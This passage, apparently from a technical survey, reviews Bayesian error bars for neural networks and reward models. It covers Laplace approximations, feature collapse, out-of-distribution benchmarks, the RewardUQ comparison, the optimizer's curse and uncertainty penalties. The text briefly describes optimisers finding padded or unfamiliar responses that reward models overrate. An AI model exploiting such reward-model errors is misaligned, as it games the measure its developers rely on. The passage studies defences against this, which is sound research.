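In one dimension, each added feature is max(0, z − c), which is zero up to a kink at c and then rises linearly. Place the kinks at even spacing from zero outwards, and give each feature's weight a mean of zero and a variance of τ² times the spacing. At a point z, only the features with kinks below z are active. As the spacing shrinks, their total variance becomes

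τ² ∫₀ᶻ (z − c)² dc = τ²z³/3

With finitely many kinks, no new features switch on beyond the last one, so the variance grows only quadratically. With infinitely many, the standard deviation grows like z^1.5 while the mean still grows like z. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation therefore shrinks like 1/√z, and the confidence tends to one half. The proofs for the infinite version also cover more than two classes.

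The added variance is negligible near zero, so Kristiadi and colleagues centre and rescale the inputs to place the training data near zero. They can then add this variance to an existing error bar without retraining or changing the mean prediction. For inputs with many coordinates, they apply the same method to each coordinate and average the variances.

However, the training data barely constrain τ², because the new features are nearly inactive on them. The theorem guarantees that confidence eventually falls towards chance, but the user has to set how far from the data this happens by choosing τ². In the one-weight example, the confidence at z = 10 is 0.68 if τ² = 1 and 0.91 if τ² = 0.01. At z = 100, it is 0.56 and 0.85 respectively.

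### A ceiling on last-layer variance

The results so far assume that features can grow without limit. Large language models usually normalise their final features, and a reward model built on one of them typically passes the normalised features to its linear head. The variance of a reward then has a ceiling. The last-layer Hessian is H = C + λI, where the data's curvature C has no negative eigenvalues. Every eigenvalue of H is therefore at least λ, every eigenvalue of H⁻¹ is at most 1/λ, and

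zᵀH⁻¹z ≤ ‖z‖²/λ

The two sides are equal when z lies entirely in directions that the data leave undetermined.

A common form of normalisation divides the features by their root mean square, which fixes ‖z‖² at the number of features. Learned scale factors change this value, but they are constant after training. With 4,096 features, the standard deviation of a reward is at most 64/√λ for any text. Two feature vectors of length 64 can differ by at most 128, so the standard deviation of a reward difference is at most 128/√λ.

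The scaling theorems do not apply directly to such a model, because a piece of text cannot be multiplied by 100 and multiplying the features before normalisation has no effect. The trained reward also cannot exceed 64‖ŵ‖. The infinitely many extra features would add little variance if they acted on normalised features.

All responses now lie on a sphere, so a response can be unfamiliar only in its direction. In a direction where the data contribute curvature h, the standard deviation is 64/√(h + λ), which reaches its maximum of 64/√λ only when h is zero. The error bar on an unfamiliar response therefore depends on the direction to which the earlier layers map it.

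### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

Training does little to make the earlier layers keep information that does not help predict the annotators' choices. Repetitive responses may therefore end up with almost the same features as ordinary ones, a problem called feature collapse.

A last-layer posterior then gives both kinds of response nearly the same error bar. The standard deviation √(zᵀΣz) obeys the triangle inequality, so two responses whose features are a distance e apart have error bars that differ by at most e/√λ.

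Putting the Gaussian on all the weights helps only if the gradients still differ. Take the earlier network w₁ · ReLU(w₂x), trained to w₁ = w₂ = 1 on positive inputs. For any negative x, the hidden unit outputs zero and the output's gradient with respect to both weights is zero. Linearised Laplace therefore predicts 0 ± 0 even at x = −1,000, far from the training data.

Feature vectors can also converge on a few directions as they grow longer. If the MNIST network maps all scaled noise to directions in which the training digits leave little uncertainty, the mean will be many standard deviations from zero. That would explain the 99.9 per cent confidence, though other explanations are possible.

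One remedy is to constrain the earlier layers during training so that inputs which are far apart keep distinct features. Liu and colleagues did this in 2020 with SNGP, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. SNGP must be applied during training or fine-tuning, so it lacks the main convenience of Laplace's method, which needs no further training. It also requires a sensible measure of distance between inputs, which is harder to define for paragraphs than for images.

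### Gaps between clusters

An input can be unfamiliar even when it lies within the range of the training data. A reward model might have been trained on many two-sentence answers and many long essays but nothing in between, and an optimiser could well settle on an answer of intermediate length.

Suppose there are 50 measurements at x = −1 and 50 at x = 1, the noise has standard deviation 1, and λ = 1. The table gives the standard deviation of the output midway between the two clusters and at one of them, for two sets of fixed features.

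| Features | Covariance | s.d. at x = 0 | s.d. at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and x | full | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(x) | full | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(x) | diagonal | 0.07 | 0.20 |

With a constant and a slope as features, the error bar is narrower in the gap between two groups of data than at the data, because the data at the two ends determine the line and the model does not allow for a bend. The same happens in a last-layer approximation whenever the features in the gap are a weighted average of those at the ends, which is the case when the whole stretch lies in one linear region of a ReLU network. By the triangle inequality, the standard deviation in the gap is then at most the same weighted average of the standard deviations at the ends.

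The second pair of features allows a bend at x = 0. The data at x = 1 determine 2w₁ + w₂, but the output at x = 0 is w₁, which remains uncertain. The full covariance includes this uncertainty, which widens the error bar. The diagonal version treats w₁ as well determined because w₁ has a large curvature of its own, so its error bar in the gap is the narrowest in the table.

Foong, Li and colleagues found in *"In-Between" Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) that mean-field variational inference was badly overconfident between separated clusters of data, while linearised Laplace did much better on small networks. A year later, Foong, Burt and colleagues proved a related limit for networks with one hidden layer and independent Gaussian weights. At certain points between two inputs, the network's output variance cannot exceed the sum of its variances at those two inputs. This holds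 for any means and variances of the weights, so better optimisation would not help.

### Directions in which the data never vary

Too much prior uncertainty can also reduce accuracy when one averages the predictions of real networks. The HMC study described earlier found that samples close to the true posterior lost accuracy on corrupted images. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, HMC was 44 per cent accurate and one ordinary network was 69 per cent accurate, although HMC had been more accurate on clean images.

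In MNIST, the pixels near the border are zero in every training image. The first-layer weights attached to these pixels are therefore multiplied by zero and don't affect the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for these weights is exactly the prior. The MAP estimate sets them to zero, because only the weight decay term depends on them.

Suppose noise gives a border pixel the value c. This does not change the MAP network's output. In the posterior samples, however, a random weight multiplies the pixel, and the effect does not average out. If the other inputs to a hidden ReLU unit add up to zero, the pixel raises the unit's average output across samples from 0 to 0.4c/√λ, because ReLU sets the negative half of the distribution to zero. The later layers were not trained on such activations.

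The same argument applies to any linear dependence in the inputs. If some weighted sum of the pixels is constant throughout the training set, the posterior equals the prior in the matching direction of weight space. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the image, the relevant dependence is within small patches. Shifting the digits does little harm because it barely changes these patches. Noise is much more harmful because it breaks the dependence.

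Izmailov and colleagues compared three methods on a fully connected network trained on MNIST. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Clean | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 98.5 | 70.6 | 50.6 | 34.1 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 97.9 | 62.5 | 68.9 | 47.7 |
| HMC | 98.2 | 43.2 | 22.3 | 34.8 |

HMC was far less accurate than MAP on noise and brightness but about as accurate on stripes. Its uncertainty estimates did not make up for the lost accuracy. For a CIFAR-10 network under the heaviest pixelation, HMC had worse likelihood and calibration than the single MAP network.

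A small training set has a similar effect because it leaves more directions without variation. With 50 training digits, HMC was 53.4 per cent accurate and MAP was 66.4 per cent accurate. With 1,000 digits, they were equally accurate.

A Gaussian with a full covariance would share HMC's problem, because variational inference would correctly match the prior in directions the data do not determine. Mean-field inference mostly avoids the problem because it cannot represent a direction that mixes several weights, but it still has the problem with pixels that are always zero. Ensembles avoid it because each member is roughly a MAP estimate. This robustness is a drawback for anyone who wants a warning, because members that have all learned to ignore a direction will not disagree when an input moves along it. Without weight decay, the members would keep their random starting weights in that direction,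 and their disagreement would reflect the initialisation.

For a model that is linear in its weights, the same prior uncertainty does not harm the predictions. If an input moves out of the span of the training inputs by an orthogonal vector v, the mean prediction stays the same and its variance grows by ‖v‖²/λ. Linearised and last-layer Laplace both use models that are linear in their weights, with v a change in gradients for the first and in features for the second, so they provide the wider error bars that conservative optimisation needs.

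Izmailov and colleagues' remedy, the EmpCov prior, works the opposite way. It gives the first-layer weights the covariance αS + εI, where S is the covariance of the training inputs and ε is small. The weights then have almost no freedom in directions where the training inputs never vary. For a convolutional network on noisy MNIST digits, this prior raised HMC's accuracy from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent.

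That is sensible for border pixels, which are irrelevant to the digit. In the length-and-facts example, the same prior would reduce the standard deviation for a padded response from 0.71 to about 0.05, because length and facts never varied separately. This amounts to confidently assuming that the difference between length and facts does not matter. The training data look the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether that assumption is right.

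### How much of the answer is the prior

A better approximation of the posterior would not solve this. D'Angelo and Henning, in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021), removed approximation error by studying infinitely wide networks. Under a suitable prior, such a network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions defined by a kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between the outputs at two inputs. The exact posterior variance at x is

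k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

where X is the set of training inputs and K contains the kernel values between them, plus the noise variance on its diagonal. They found that with common architectures even this exact posterior did not necessarily behave well on unfamiliar inputs. Finite networks with approximate inference gave consistent results.

The formula suggests why. If the kernel fades with distance, the second term vanishes far from the data and the variance returns to its prior value. The kernel of a ReLU network does not fade like this. Without bias terms, every function the network produces satisfies f(δx) = δf(x) for positive δ. If the data fix f(x) at 2 ± 0.1, then f(100x) is 200 ± 10, which is the same relative uncertainty. Infinite width alone therefore does not make relative uncertainty grow far from the data. Kristiadi and colleagues obtained that growth by spacing the kinks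 evenly out to infinity, unlike in an ordinary infinitely wide network. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) stresses that the kernel depends on the activation function, so a routine design choice can change the error bars far from the data.

D'Angelo and Henning also point out that Bayesian inference does not inherently produce high uncertainty on new inputs. If the prior allows only a few functions, the data may rule out all but one, and uncertainty then disappears everywhere. The one-weight model with 10,000 comparisons is close to this case. Its narrow error bar at 1,000 citations is correct if rewards are linear in citations, and badly wrong if they aren't.

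It is hard to express a belief about unfamiliar inputs as a prior on weights, since nobody knows what an individual weight means. Antorán Cabiscol considers handcrafted weight priors a lost cause and works with pretrained networks as they are. Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-LAPLACE*, instead put the prior on the function that the network computes. The user chooses a Gaussian process with, for example, a given smoothness or period. Training then minimises the log loss plus a penalty for functions that are implausible under that process. The exact penalty is usually intractable for a neural network, so they evaluate it at a chosen set of context points C:

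½ (f(C) − μ(C))ᵀ K(C, C)⁻¹ (f(C) − μ(C))

where μ is the prior mean and K(C, C) contains the kernel values between the context points. After training, they linearise the network and apply Laplace's method to this objective. They report better results on tasks where prior knowledge is plentiful, such as scientific modelling, and competitive results on standard benchmarks.

For a reward model, the context points would have to include the kinds of response that an optimiser might find, or the penalty would have little direct influence on them. The method also projects the prior onto the functions that the network's gradients can express, and sets the variance of everything else to zero. The gradient of the collapsed network above is zero for every negative x, so its error bar at x = −1,000 would remain zero under any Gaussian process prior. Developers would also need a kernel for text, which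 specifies how much the rewards of two responses could plausibly differ. The easiest kernel to build would compare the reward model's features, so a repetitive response would count as familiar whenever its features were similar to those of the training responses.

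## How well the error bars flag wrong predictions

Wide error bars on unfamiliar inputs are useful only if the predictions there are wrong more often. Researchers test this in several ways, and a method can do well on one test while giving no benefit on another.

### Calibration, detection and ranking

A model stays calibrated under shift if its predicted probabilities still match observed frequencies on the new inputs. The usual measure is the expected calibration error on shifted data.

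Detection means recognising foreign inputs, which come from a source unlike the training data. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100.

Ranking means ordering predictions by their chance of being wrong. To test how well the error bars do this, one discards the most uncertain predictions and computes the accuracy of the rest. If the error bars are informative, accuracy rises as one discards more predictions.

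A model can still predict correctly on an input unlike its training data. For example, a reward model trained only on English comparisons may well choose correctly between two Portuguese answers to an arithmetic problem, one correct and one blank. The same model might rank two ordinary English answers in the wrong order because one contains a small arithmetic error.

Suppose a model gets 72 of 80 familiar comparisons right and 14 of 20 unfamiliar ones, for an overall accuracy of 86 per cent. If it could detect unfamiliar inputs perfectly, it could abstain on those 20 and be right on 90 per cent of the rest. If its error bars were instead larger for every wrong prediction than for any right one, abstaining on the 20 with the largest error bars would remove all 14 mistakes and raise accuracy on the rest to 100 per cent. This ranking ability is closest to what a conservative optimiser needs,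 because it must separate sound high scores from unsound ones, but most published results concern calibration and detection.

A network without a posterior can already rank its predictions by their predicted probabilities, so a posterior can improve the ranking only by changing it. In the one-weight reward model it never changes the ranking, because the predicted probability rises with the gap in citations whether or not one averages over the posterior. The model would therefore abstain on the same comparisons either way.

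In the length-and-facts example, averaging over the posterior can change which prediction the model abstains on first. Let both trained weights be 1 and λ = 1. If a response is three units longer than its rival but has the same number of facts, the trained weights give it a 0.95 probability of being better. If it instead has one more unit of both length and facts, the probability is 0.88. Averaging over the posterior lowers the first probability to 0.86 and leaves the second at 0.88, so the model would abstain first on the response that is only longer.

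### Calibration on shifted images

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained several kinds of model on ordinary data, then tested them on increasingly corrupted inputs. Good calibration on clean data did not guarantee good calibration on corrupted data. Temperature scaling, whose constant was chosen on clean validation data, fell behind as the corruption grew, and ensembles did best overall.

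Daxberger and colleagues later ran similar tests on rotated digits and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On clean images, the default last-layer Laplace approximation had the lowest calibration error of the seven methods they compared. On corrupted images, a last-layer version with a full empirical Fisher matrix did best, but it was slightly worse calibrated than the default on clean ones. They had picked this version for its robustness to shift after trying many variants on similar benchmarks, so its lead may be slightly overstated.

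They also used five datasets from WILDS, a collection of shifts that arise in practice, such as tumour slides from new hospitals and product reviews by new users. Last-layer Laplace was much better calibrated than the plain network, and about as good as an ensemble or temperature scaling. Matching temperature scaling is a modest achievement, because that method only divides every score by the same constant. With two classes, this never changes how the predictions rank by confidence, so it can improve calibration without helping to find the mistakes.

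### Lower confidence without better detection

To test how well networks detect unfamiliar images, Daxberger and colleagues trained them on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and showed them images from other datasets. The table gives the mean confidence on those images and the AUROC for distinguishing them from familiar ones, both in per cent.

| Method | Confidence, MNIST | Confidence, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
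|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 75.0 | 76.1 | 96.5 | 92.1 |
| Ensemble | 65.7 | 65.4 | 97.5 | 94.0 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 73.2 | 58.8 | 95.8 | 88.7 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 69.2 | 69.4 | 96.1 | 90.6 |
| SWAG | 75.8 | 68.1 | 96.5 | 91.3 |
| Laplace, default | 67.5 | 69.0 | 96.2 | 92.2 |
| Laplace, empirical Fisher | 56.1 | 55.7 | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The empirical-Fisher version lowered confidence on foreign images by about 20 points, yet its AUROC was within 0.3 points of the plain network's on both datasets, so it must have lowered confidence on familiar images too. By itself, low confidence on foreign images is therefore poor evidence that a method can tell them from familiar ones. Mean-field variational inference had the second-lowest confidence on CIFAR-10 but the worst AUROC. A classifier that gave every class the same probability for every image would have the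 lowest possible confidence and an AUROC of 50.

Only the ensemble clearly improved detection of wrong predictions, closing about a quarter of the gap between the plain network and a perfect score. It needs several training runs, whereas last-layer Laplace needs only one and adds almost no computation to it.

### Training the uncertainty on outliers

A single λ gives little control over which inputs get wide error bars. *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds hidden units to provide more control. Their outgoing weights to the original network are zero, so they leave every output unchanged, but under a Laplace approximation those weights are uncertain, which adds to the variance.

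For one extra unit in the last hidden layer of a two-class network, with activation a(x) and no correlation with the other weights, the added variance is

a(x)² / (Σ sᵢ a(xᵢ)² + λ)

where the sum runs over the training data and sᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) as before. At λ = 1, a unit that is silent on the training data but has an activation of 3 on an outlier adds a variance of 9 there. If its activation were also 3 on 1,000 training examples with sᵢ = ¼, it would add only 0.004. Kristiadi and colleagues train the units' incoming weights to give confident predictions on familiar inputs and uncertain ones on a set of outliers. This takes about 20 seconds for the image classifier in their main experiments.

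The outliers were shrunken ImageNet pictures. On CIFAR-10, the extra units reduced the calibration error of last-layer Laplace from 10.9 to 7.5 per cent, but temperature scaling of the plain network gave a lower error of 4.5 per cent. On rotated digits, Laplace with the extra units did better than both ordinary Laplace and an ensemble.

The detection score is the share of one group that a detector misclassifies when its threshold is set so that it classifies 95 per cent of the other group correctly. Lower is better, and the figures are averages over six sets of out-of-distribution images.

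| Method | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 25.9 | 53.1 | 80.1 |
| Ensemble of five | 11.9 | 47.6 | 59.3 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 25.5 | 48.5 | 78.3 |
| Laplace with extra units | 21.1 | 39.5 | 71.9 |
| Laplace with λ tuned on outliers | 22.0 | 23.7 | 75.4 |
| Laplace on a network trained with outliers | 1.7 | 27.4 | 59.6 |

The extra units helped on these three datasets but raised the error rate on MNIST from 4.9 to 5.8 per cent, although Kristiadi and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. On CIFAR-10, using outliers to choose λ worked much better than adding the units. On SVHN and CIFAR-100, an older method called outlier exposure, which includes outliers when training the network itself, worked much better. The biggest gains over ordinary Laplace came from having examples of what to flag. Such examples would be hard to get for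 a reward model, because its developers don't know in advance which strange responses an optimiser will find.

### Detection without the curvature

*Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2023) uses the data's curvature to choose λ by the evidence, then leaves the curvature out of the last-layer covariance and keeps only the prior's λI. The posterior covariance becomes I/λ, which is the same in every direction. A second version never computes the curvature.

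They tested both on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for out-of-distribution detection, with a small image classifier and three random seeds. Test sets that resemble the training classes are called "near", and the rest "far". The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
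| Plain network | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| Laplace, Kronecker factors | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 81.7 | 88.9 |
| Laplace, Gauss–Newton | 88.9 | 91.5 | 81.4 | 80.0 | 81.8 | 89.4 |
| Laplace, empirical Fisher | 89.5 | 92.1 | 81.7 | 80.2 | 81.9 | 89.5 |
| Identity matrix | 90.0 | 92.5 | 81.5 | 80.8 | 81.9 | 89.5 |
| Identity, no curvature computed | 90.6 | 93.2 | 81.4 | 82.5 | 80.7 | 89.8 |

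The identity matrix beat the best ordinary Laplace version by at most 0.6 points, though the paper calls the improvement significant. On ImageNet-200, the plain network beat every version of Laplace, with or without curvature. On both CIFAR datasets, Kronecker-factored Laplace, the default in the laplace library, scored almost the same as the plain network.

It may seem odd that discarding the data's curvature helps at all. With covariance I/λ, every class score has variance ‖z‖²/λ, where z is the feature vector. The usual closed-form approximation then divides all the scores by

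√(1 + π‖z‖²/(8λ))

before turning them into probabilities. This is temperature scaling with a temperature that depends on the length of the feature vector. At λ = 2.76, the value that Zhdanov and colleagues found for CIFAR-10, the temperature is 2.1 for a vector of length 5 and 3.9 for a vector of length 10. Doubling the features doubles the scores, apart from any constant terms, and the higher temperature cancels most of the increase. The confidence therefore depends mainly on the direction of the features. That may well be a better signal for detection, but it involves no knowledge of which directions the training data support.

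In the version that never computes the curvature, even λ depends little on the data. When the data's curvature is zero, the two log λ terms in the evidence formula given earlier cancel, and only −(λ/2)‖ŵ‖² depends on λ. The evidence then always rises as λ falls, so the value chosen must depend on when the tuning stops. This version still had the best scores in the table on three of the six tests. Changing λ from 1 to 7 lowered the AUROC for near images on CIFAR-10 from 90.3 to 88.8, a larger difference than that between the identity matrix and the empirical Fisher.

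Zhdanov and colleagues blame the curvature's few enormous eigenvalues, which they say fit the data poorly when the classes are well separated. As evidence, they trained classifiers on five very different classes, then replaced the classes one by one with types of tree. Ordinary Laplace did worse than the identity matrix on the distinct classes and better on the trees. They also found that an optimiser that seeks flat minima raised ordinary Laplace's score to 91.9 on near images for CIFAR-10. The training method therefore mattered more than the choice of matrix afterwards.

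These results do not justify dropping the curvature from a reward model. If a reward model normalises its final features to a fixed length, the identity matrix gives every response almost the same error bar. It gives different error bars to differences in reward, but for poor reasons. In the length-and-facts example at λ = 1, the identity matrix gives the reward difference a standard deviation of 1 for one extra unit of length, and 1.41 for one extra unit of both length and facts. With the full curvature, these are 0.71 and 0.10. The identity matrix therefore gives a wider error bar to the familiar kind of response, which adds facts along with length, than to the padded kind, which adds only length.

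The experiment undermines the use of detection scores as evidence for a posterior. If an approximation can ignore the training data and still score as well as one that uses them, a high score is not evidence that the error bars reflect what the data support. Daxberger and colleagues found something similar when they compared curvature matrices. The empirical Fisher did better at detection than the Gauss–Newton matrix, even though only the Gauss–Newton matrix matches the posterior of the linearised network. The Gauss–Newton matrix did better on familiar data. Roy and colleagues remark that the practical benefits of a posterior are often too small to justify the extra computation, which seems right for detecting foreign images.

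### Calibration of fine-tuned language models

A language model fine-tuned on a small set of questions is usually badly overconfident, so a posterior can help more. In the comparison by Cong and colleagues described earlier, Laplace-LoRA more than halved the calibration error and left accuracy almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues had already found that the method also improved calibration under distribution shift, when a model was fine-tuned on one set of science questions and tested on others, including questions on academic subjects such as law and computer science.

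Much of this improvement could come from lower confidence everywhere. Suppose a model answers 79.2 per cent of questions correctly, as Laplace-LoRA did, and reports that same confidence in every answer. Its calibration error is zero, and its negative log-likelihood is 0.51 if every question has two options, or 0.74 if every question has four and it splits the remaining probability equally. On a mixture of two-option and four-option questions, the model without a posterior scored 1.74 and Laplace-LoRA scored 0.55. A model could therefore achieve most of that drop without any information about which answers are wrong. Accuracy after abstaining would show how much Laplace-LoRA adds beyond this.

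### Four methods for reward models

For reward models, *RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison so far. It covers four methods:

- An ensemble of 20 small networks on top of one fixed language model. A penalty keeps each network close to its own random starting weights, so that the members stay different.
- An ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head.
- A language model trained directly on the comparisons by direct preference optimisation (DPO). By the exact solution for KL-penalised training in the first section, the reward of a response is β times the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference, plus a constant for the prompt. The method randomly sets some final features to zero, recomputes the reward, and repeats this 20 times. The spread is the uncertainty.
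- A Bayesian linear head, which is the last-layer Laplace approximation.

The starting models were general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons. The researchers ran the adapter ensemble and the DPO method only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require. They tuned each method on UltraFeedback, then trained it on UltraFeedback and two other preference datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They tested all the resulting models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs for chat, safety and reasoning.

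### What *RewardUQ* measures

Each method gives a reward and an uncertainty, from which *RewardUQ* builds an interval: the reward plus or minus a multiple of the uncertainty. It counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of confident ones among them. The ranking score is

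CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T)

The score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident mistakes. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, and is confident in 50 of its correct predictions and 5 of its mistakes. It scores 0.46 and is right in 91 per cent of its confident cases. A second model with the same accuracy is confident in 62 correct predictions and 10 mistakes. It also scores 0.46, but is right in only 86 per cent of its confident cases. The first model would probably suit a conservative optimiser better, so the ranking score cannot replace accuracy after abstaining on the unconfident cases.

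*RewardUQ* also measures the calibration error of the stated probabilities and, separately, of their upper and lower bounds. The second error counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside the bounds. Setting the bounds to 0 and 1 for every comparison would give zero error, so a low error means little unless the intervals are also narrow.

The definition of confidence has a more serious weakness for the Bayesian head. In the earlier example of responses with 100 and 101 citations, the two intervals overlap almost completely, although the difference between the rewards is far less uncertain than either reward. Comparing separate intervals ignores the error that the two rewards share, including any uncertainty about the constant for the prompt. *RewardUQ* limits this problem for its ensembles by adding a term that centres their rewards around zero. For the Bayesian head, it multiplies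 the standard deviation by 0.5, compared with 2 for the small-network ensemble and the DPO method. This narrows every interval by the same factor, so it cannot correct for some pairs sharing more error than others.

### Which method did best

The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings, but it scored worse than the ensemble of small networks when both were trained on UltraFeedback. *RewardUQ* therefore does not firmly recommend one over the other.

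The starting model and its size had more effect than the choice of method. Both methods that keep the language model fixed did much better on Skywork than on the general Qwen3 models. On Qwen3 they did worse than the adapter ensemble and the DPO method, which also adjust earlier layers. This would be expected if a general language model's final features do not clearly separate good responses from bad ones, because no distribution over the head can restore information the features lack. The researchers point out that most earlier work began with general models and could have done better with a starting model already trained to predict preferences.

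The Bayesian head's Hessian includes only the comparisons used to fit the head, not the 26 million that shaped the features, so Skywork's advantage does not mean that its posterior is more complete.

Larger models had better ranking scores, but the improvement shrank as size increased. Confident correct predictions increased faster than confident mistakes decreased, and the researchers attribute the smaller gains to overconfidence in larger models. Calibration errors were mostly below 10 per cent for all four methods, and errors for the bounds were mostly below 4 per cent. The main exception was the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the error for the bounds rose sharply.

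The best λ for the Bayesian head varied from 0.001 to 0.1 across starting models, the full range searched. The search used held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, which are not enough to determine how wide the error bars should be on unfamiliar responses, so the selected models could behave very differently on such responses.

The comparison also lacks a simple control: a reward model with no posterior that abstains when the gap between two rewards is small. *RewardUQ* mentions such methods but does not test them, so its results cannot show whether error bars that vary between responses are better at identifying mistakes than the size of the gap. *RewardUQ* also omits the factor sᵢ from the Hessian, as described earlier, so the Bayesian head it tests is not quite the Laplace approximation. Including the factor might change the order of the methods in either direction.

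*RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to judge the uncertainty estimates without the complications of further training, and it does not test best-of-n either. The responses in RewardBench existed before any of these reward models scored them, whereas an optimiser would search for responses with high scores. Among those, the share of confident mistakes could be much larger.

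## From a reward posterior to a conservative objective

Most proposals for using a reward posterior lower a response's score when its error bar is wide. An uncertain score could be too low as easily as too high, but the usual argument for lowering it is that an optimiser favours high-scoring responses, so it tends to select those whose scores are too high.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the winning estimate will be too high on average, because an option is more likely to win if its error is positive. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

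There is a short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). Write e for the estimates and t for the true values. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

e_a − t_a ≥ e_a − t_b ≥ e_b − t_b

The first step holds because no true value exceeds t_b, and the second because no estimate exceeds e_a. The choice of b does not depend on the estimates, so e_b − t_b averages to zero. The winner's error therefore averages to zero or more.

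If three options are equally good and their errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The bias rises to 1.54 with ten options and to about 3.9 with 12,500, the number of responses that Yang and colleagues drew per prompt. It is smaller when the true values differ, because the best option then wins more often. The original paper understated the bias in this case because of a simulation error. For three true values spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it from 0.22 to 0.54.

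An error that all the estimates share causes no such bias, because it does not affect which option is chosen. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen option's estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time. If they are identical, it is too high only half the time.

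When some estimates are noisier than others, the curse can also lead to a bad choice. A reader's comment on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. The other nine hold 45 each, but the commenter added the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die to each of their labels, and the highest came out at 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

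### Posterior means already correct for selection

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine the estimates with a prior and choose the option with the highest posterior mean. Suppose that, before seeing the labels, one expects about 45 coins per box, with a standard deviation of 5. The dice add noise with a standard deviation of 8.2. Treating the noise as Gaussian, the posterior mean for the box labelled 60 is

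45 + 15 × 25/(25 + 66.5) = 49.1

so the box with the exact label wins.

This works because a posterior mean is right on average over all the situations that would produce the same data, whereas an ordinary unbiased estimate is right on average over repeated measurements of the same option. If the selection rule uses only the data, the data determine which option wins, and that option's expected true value is its posterior mean, so the average error is zero. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) quotes Dawid's 1994 statement of this principle, that the posterior for a quantity is the same whether one chose the quantity before or after seeing the data. The principle also explains why overoptimisation cannot occur in the idealised case of Aouad and colleagues.

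Someone who trusts the posterior and wants the highest average reward doesn't need to penalise uncertainty. Suppose response A has a reward of 2 ± 0.5 and response B has 3 ± 1.5. If these posteriors are correct, choosing A because it is more certain lowers the reward by 1 on average.

A trained reward model already includes some of this correction. In the one-weight example, weight decay reduced the weight from 1.386 to 0.897. But the accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the prior. If the prior standard deviation for the boxes were 10 instead of 5, the posterior mean for the box labelled 60 would be 54, and that box would win after all.

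### Risk aversion and distrust

A penalty therefore needs some other justification. A developer may be risk-averse and accept a lower average reward to avoid very bad responses. They may also distrust the posterior, because its prior may be wrong, its Gaussian shape is an approximation, and optimisation leads to responses where nobody has checked it.

Selection makes a wrong prior more harmful, as Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a paper on online experiments at Meta. If true rewards vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in their estimates has the same standard deviation, the correct posterior mean is half the estimate. A prior with a standard deviation of 3 would instead give nine-tenths of the estimate. For a response picked at random, this error averages out to zero. But the highest of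 12,500 estimates is about 5.5, and there the wrong prior overstates the reward by about 2.2.

Subtracting 2.2 from every score would correct the overestimate but leave the same response in first place. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is also about experiments, distinguishes between overestimating the chosen option and failing to choose the best one, and shows that the right correction depends on the decision-maker's objective. When optimising a language model, the objective is to choose the best response. A penalty can improve that choice only if it tends to be larger for overrated responses than for good ones.

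### Three ways to penalise uncertainty

Write μ and σ for the posterior mean and standard deviation of a response's reward, and k for a constant that the developer chooses. The common rules are

standard-deviation penalty: μ − kσ

variance penalty: μ − kσ²

worst member: the lowest score that any member of an ensemble gives

Yang and colleagues use the first two with Laplace-LoRA, although their paper puts each subscript on the wrong formula. In 2024, Coste and colleagues introduced the variance penalty and the worst-member rule for ensembles of reward models.

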